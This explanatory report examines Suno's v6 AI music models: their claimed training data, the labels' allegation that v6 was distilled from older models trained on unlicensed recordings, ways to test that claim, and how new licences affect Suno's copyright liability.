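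### What Suno says v6 was trained on

Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data than it used for earlier models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). He said v6 drew on music licensed from partners, user data, and what Suno's team had learned about building models. He said the data included nothing from Universal or Sony.

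At launch, most of the licensed music was probably Warner's. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) mentions only Warner's music and user data in the initial training, and Suno was still adding music from BMG and Believe. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* notes that Suno had not disclosed which catalogues it used or how much music they contained. Brody declined to give specifics to a reporter for Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*.

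How Suno uses its users' data is less clear. Suno generates two versions of a song for each request, and it told Music Business Worldwide that it learns from signals about which one people prefer, not from audio they upload. At 7 million tracks a day, it could collect up to 3.5 million comparisons. But its terms of service let it use anything people submit or generate to improve its models, and its California notice lists users' content as a source of training data.

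Users can no longer generate new songs with the older models. Suno's *v6 FAQ* says they keep the songs they made with those models and can remaster or cover them using v6. Taking the models off the website doesn't necessarily mean Suno deleted them. Suno told the court in October that it was preserving relevant data, so it presumably still has the old recordings.

The main changes all have a history from before the leak:

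| Change | First promised | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed models | November 2025 | Launched |
| Retirement of older models | November 2025 | Done |
| Paid and limited downloads | November 2025 | Monthly cap in place |
| Products built around artists who opt in | November 2025 | In development |

Dynamoi's blog post *Suno Ends User Ownership in 2026 Pivot With…* (December 2025) already described the retirement of the models and the limits on downloads. According to Jack Righteous' *Suno Licensed Model Era*, Suno said again in June 2026 that its first model made with the music industry would arrive within months. The leak could therefore have affected, at most, the exact launch date.

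### The labels' case against v6

Universal and Sony challenged v6 nine days after its launch, in their second suit. Their argument doesn't require Suno to have fed their recordings directly into the new model. As Schwarzkopp reports the complaint, the alleged route has three steps:

1. Suno copied the labels' recordings to train its older models.
2. Those models generated songs.
3. Suno trained v6 on those songs, so that it would reproduce what the older models had learned.

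The labels call this knowledge distillation, and describe v6 as "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They also object to Suno's use of preference signals from people who used the older models, according to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026). Shulman's comments on a Billboard podcast give the labels some support. Schwarzkopp reports that he said v6 builds on its predecessors' outputs and user data, and on experience with those models.

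Suno called the accusations fundamentally wrong in fact and in law. Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* that Suno said v6 learned from licensed content, the community's contributions and preference signals, and the team's accumulated knowledge. Schwarzkopp took this as confirmation that Suno had trained v6 on songs from the older models.

The statement is less explicit than that, since a "contribution" could be a prompt or a set of lyrics. But Shulman's remark and the California notice also suggest that Suno used generated songs, so it probably did use some. Its assurance to Music Business Worldwide covered only audio that people uploaded, not audio they generated.

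### What one model can inherit from another

How much v6 could have inherited from the older models depends on how Suno used them. The most direct method would be to copy an old model's parameters and continue training, so that v6 started with everything the old model had learned, including any passages it had memorised. Brody's phrase "from scratch" rules this out if it applies to the whole system. But the software that turns sound into tokens is usually itself a trained model. If Suno reused an old one, that part of v6 would have learned from the old recordings, though mostly how to compress sound.

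Distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one. In its classic form, the new model sees the probability that the old one assigns to every possible answer, which is much more informative than the answer alone. The new model can therefore learn about things its own examples never included. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google used this method to teach a small program to read handwritten digits, but left out every example of a 3. After they adjusted one setting, the program recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test, because the old model's probabilities for the other digits had shown how much each one resembled a 3.

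A developer can also train a new model only on finished songs generated by an old one. Style, sound quality and song structure carry over fairly easily because every song has them. A particular passage from a record reaches the new model only if the old model reproduced it in a song that Suno then used for training. Such songs should be rare, since GEMA needed the original lyrics and up to 176 attempts to get its examples. But a large collection could still contain many of them. If one generated song in 100,000 contained a recognisable passage (a made-up rate), a collection of 100 million would include about 1,000 such songs.

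Preference signals pass on the least information. A click records which of two songs somebody liked, and clicks alone, however many, can't convey the melody of "Johnny B. Goode". But a model can't learn much from a preference without some information about the songs being compared, so Suno may have processed songs from the older models even if it used them only to train a program that rates music.

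If the labels are right about the route, v6 probably inherited much of the older models' general musical knowledge but very little of any one recording.

### How someone could test this

The labels got their best evidence about the older models from fingerprinting, but it is poorly suited to this question. A generated song is a new recording, so it normally won't match the recordings the model learned from. The labels' experts would do better to search v6's training files for songs made with Suno. The company's records may show where each file came from. If the older models put an inaudible watermark in their songs, the experts could also use software to look for it.

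A watermark might leave a trace in the new model. Tom Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a language model trained on another model's watermarked text retains a detectable trace of the watermark, though detection may not work as well for music.

Outsiders can examine only the songs that v6 generates. They could repeat GEMA's prompts or the labels' 2024 prompts and look for close matches to Universal's recordings. As in 2024, a producer's tag would be better evidence than a matching tune, because v6 could have learned the tune from a licensed cover.

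*수노 v6 “라이선스 음악만 학습” 내세웠지만…이름 넣자 스타일 모방곡 나왔다는 주장* (송, 2026) describes tests that Jason Isbell and the other musicians suing over their identities say they ran with artists' names. According to their amended complaint, when they entered "Carl Craig", a Detroit techno producer, all three v6 models labelled the result as Detroit techno. This may matter to a claim about Craig's identity, but it is weak evidence that v6 learned from his records, because Suno's platform apparently replaces an artist's name with a description of the style before it makes the song. Any language model trained on text about Craig could write that description without access to his music.

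The most convincing test would be to train two versions of v6, one with the material from the older models and one without it, and compare them. Only Suno could do this at full scale, and it would be expensive, but an expert with access to the data might manage a smaller version.

Even clear proof that v6 inherited from Suno's older models might not be enough for the labels. American law lets anyone imitate a sound recording, so a model that learned from imitations of Chuck Berry hasn't necessarily copied his record. The phrase "fruit of the poisonous tree" comes from criminal procedure, where it describes evidence police found through an illegal search. Copyright law has no equivalent general rule. The labels would have to show that some of the recorded sound survived in v6, or persuade the judge that Suno's liability for the older models extends to anything it built using them.

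### Suno's business since July

The commonly cited figures for Suno's size predate the leak, so they can't be used to tell whether Suno lost customers because of it. News reports in July gave subscriber and revenue numbers that had already appeared in March, according to AI Musicpreneur, and Billboard was quoting the same daily song count early in the year. The June funding round also came before the leak.

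BMG and Believe signed licensing deals with Suno after the leak. Believe announced its deal on 8 September, although it had been blocking Suno's music as recently as April, according to Axios. Artists who work with Believe or its distribution service TuneCore can now choose to take part in the deal and get paid, and Believe can distribute songs that people make with Suno.

Brody said that under these deals Suno would share part of its revenue with its partners from the launch of v6, but did not say how much. Suno had agreed before July to pay for licences, so this cost can't be attributed to the leak either.

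Universal and Sony still had no deal with Suno in September. Universal seems to object mainly to Suno's product, since it has licensed music to two other AI companies, Udio and Klay. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) explains that Universal prefers a "walled garden", where people can remix songs by artists who have agreed to it but can't release the results elsewhere. Udio changed its service to fit that model. Suno plans to offer something similar, which *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes as "opt-in experiences built around individual artists", but it also wants to keep its ordinary generator and downloads.

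Round Hill has said it doesn't intend to settle, and SOCAN, a Canadian collecting society, sued Suno in Canada on 2 September. The harm to Suno that can most clearly be traced to the leak is legal. Customers sued over the breach, and Round Hill and Gerencia used the leaked details about Bright Data. Suno announced an outside audit after the breach, but the audit reviews what happened and doesn't by itself make customers' data safer.

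### Whether the new licences make the old data irrelevant

If Suno's copying in 2023 and 2024 was unlawful, the labels can claim damages for it even if v6 involved no unlawful copying. A company infringes copyright when it makes an unlawful copy, and using different music later doesn't undo the infringement. Dynamoi therefore went much too far in predicting that replacing the models would effectively "scrub" Suno's platform of liability.

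A licence normally covers only the music of the company that grants it. Warner's settlement ended Warner's claims, and BMG's agreement dealt with Suno's earlier use of its music, but neither company can waive Universal's claims over the copying of its recordings. Similarly, Judge Alsup wrote in the Anthropic case that the company's later purchase of some books it had downloaded from pirate libraries would not excuse the downloads, although it might affect the amount of statutory damages.

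The change still helps Suno. The labels want a court order to stop the infringement, and that order would be less disruptive now that Suno has retired the models they first sued over, though judges don't usually treat such a request as moot just because a company has stopped, since it could start again. The new models may also limit the harm the labels can prove. Songs generated before September 2026 came from models trained on unlicensed recordings, but the labels probably need to win their argument about v6 to claim for losses from later songs.

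In other ways the licences help the labels. They cite the deals with Warner, BMG and Believe in their complaint as evidence that AI companies can buy training rights, which weakens Suno's fair use defence. The labels can also ask why Suno needed to copy their recordings if it could build v6, which it calls its best model yet, without Universal's and Sony's music. Their accusation that Suno still uses those recordings indirectly becomes more plausible if v6 is so good because it learned from the older models. Suno can respond with Brody's explanation that most of the improvement came from better methods, which would mean that it needed less data in 2026 than in 2023.
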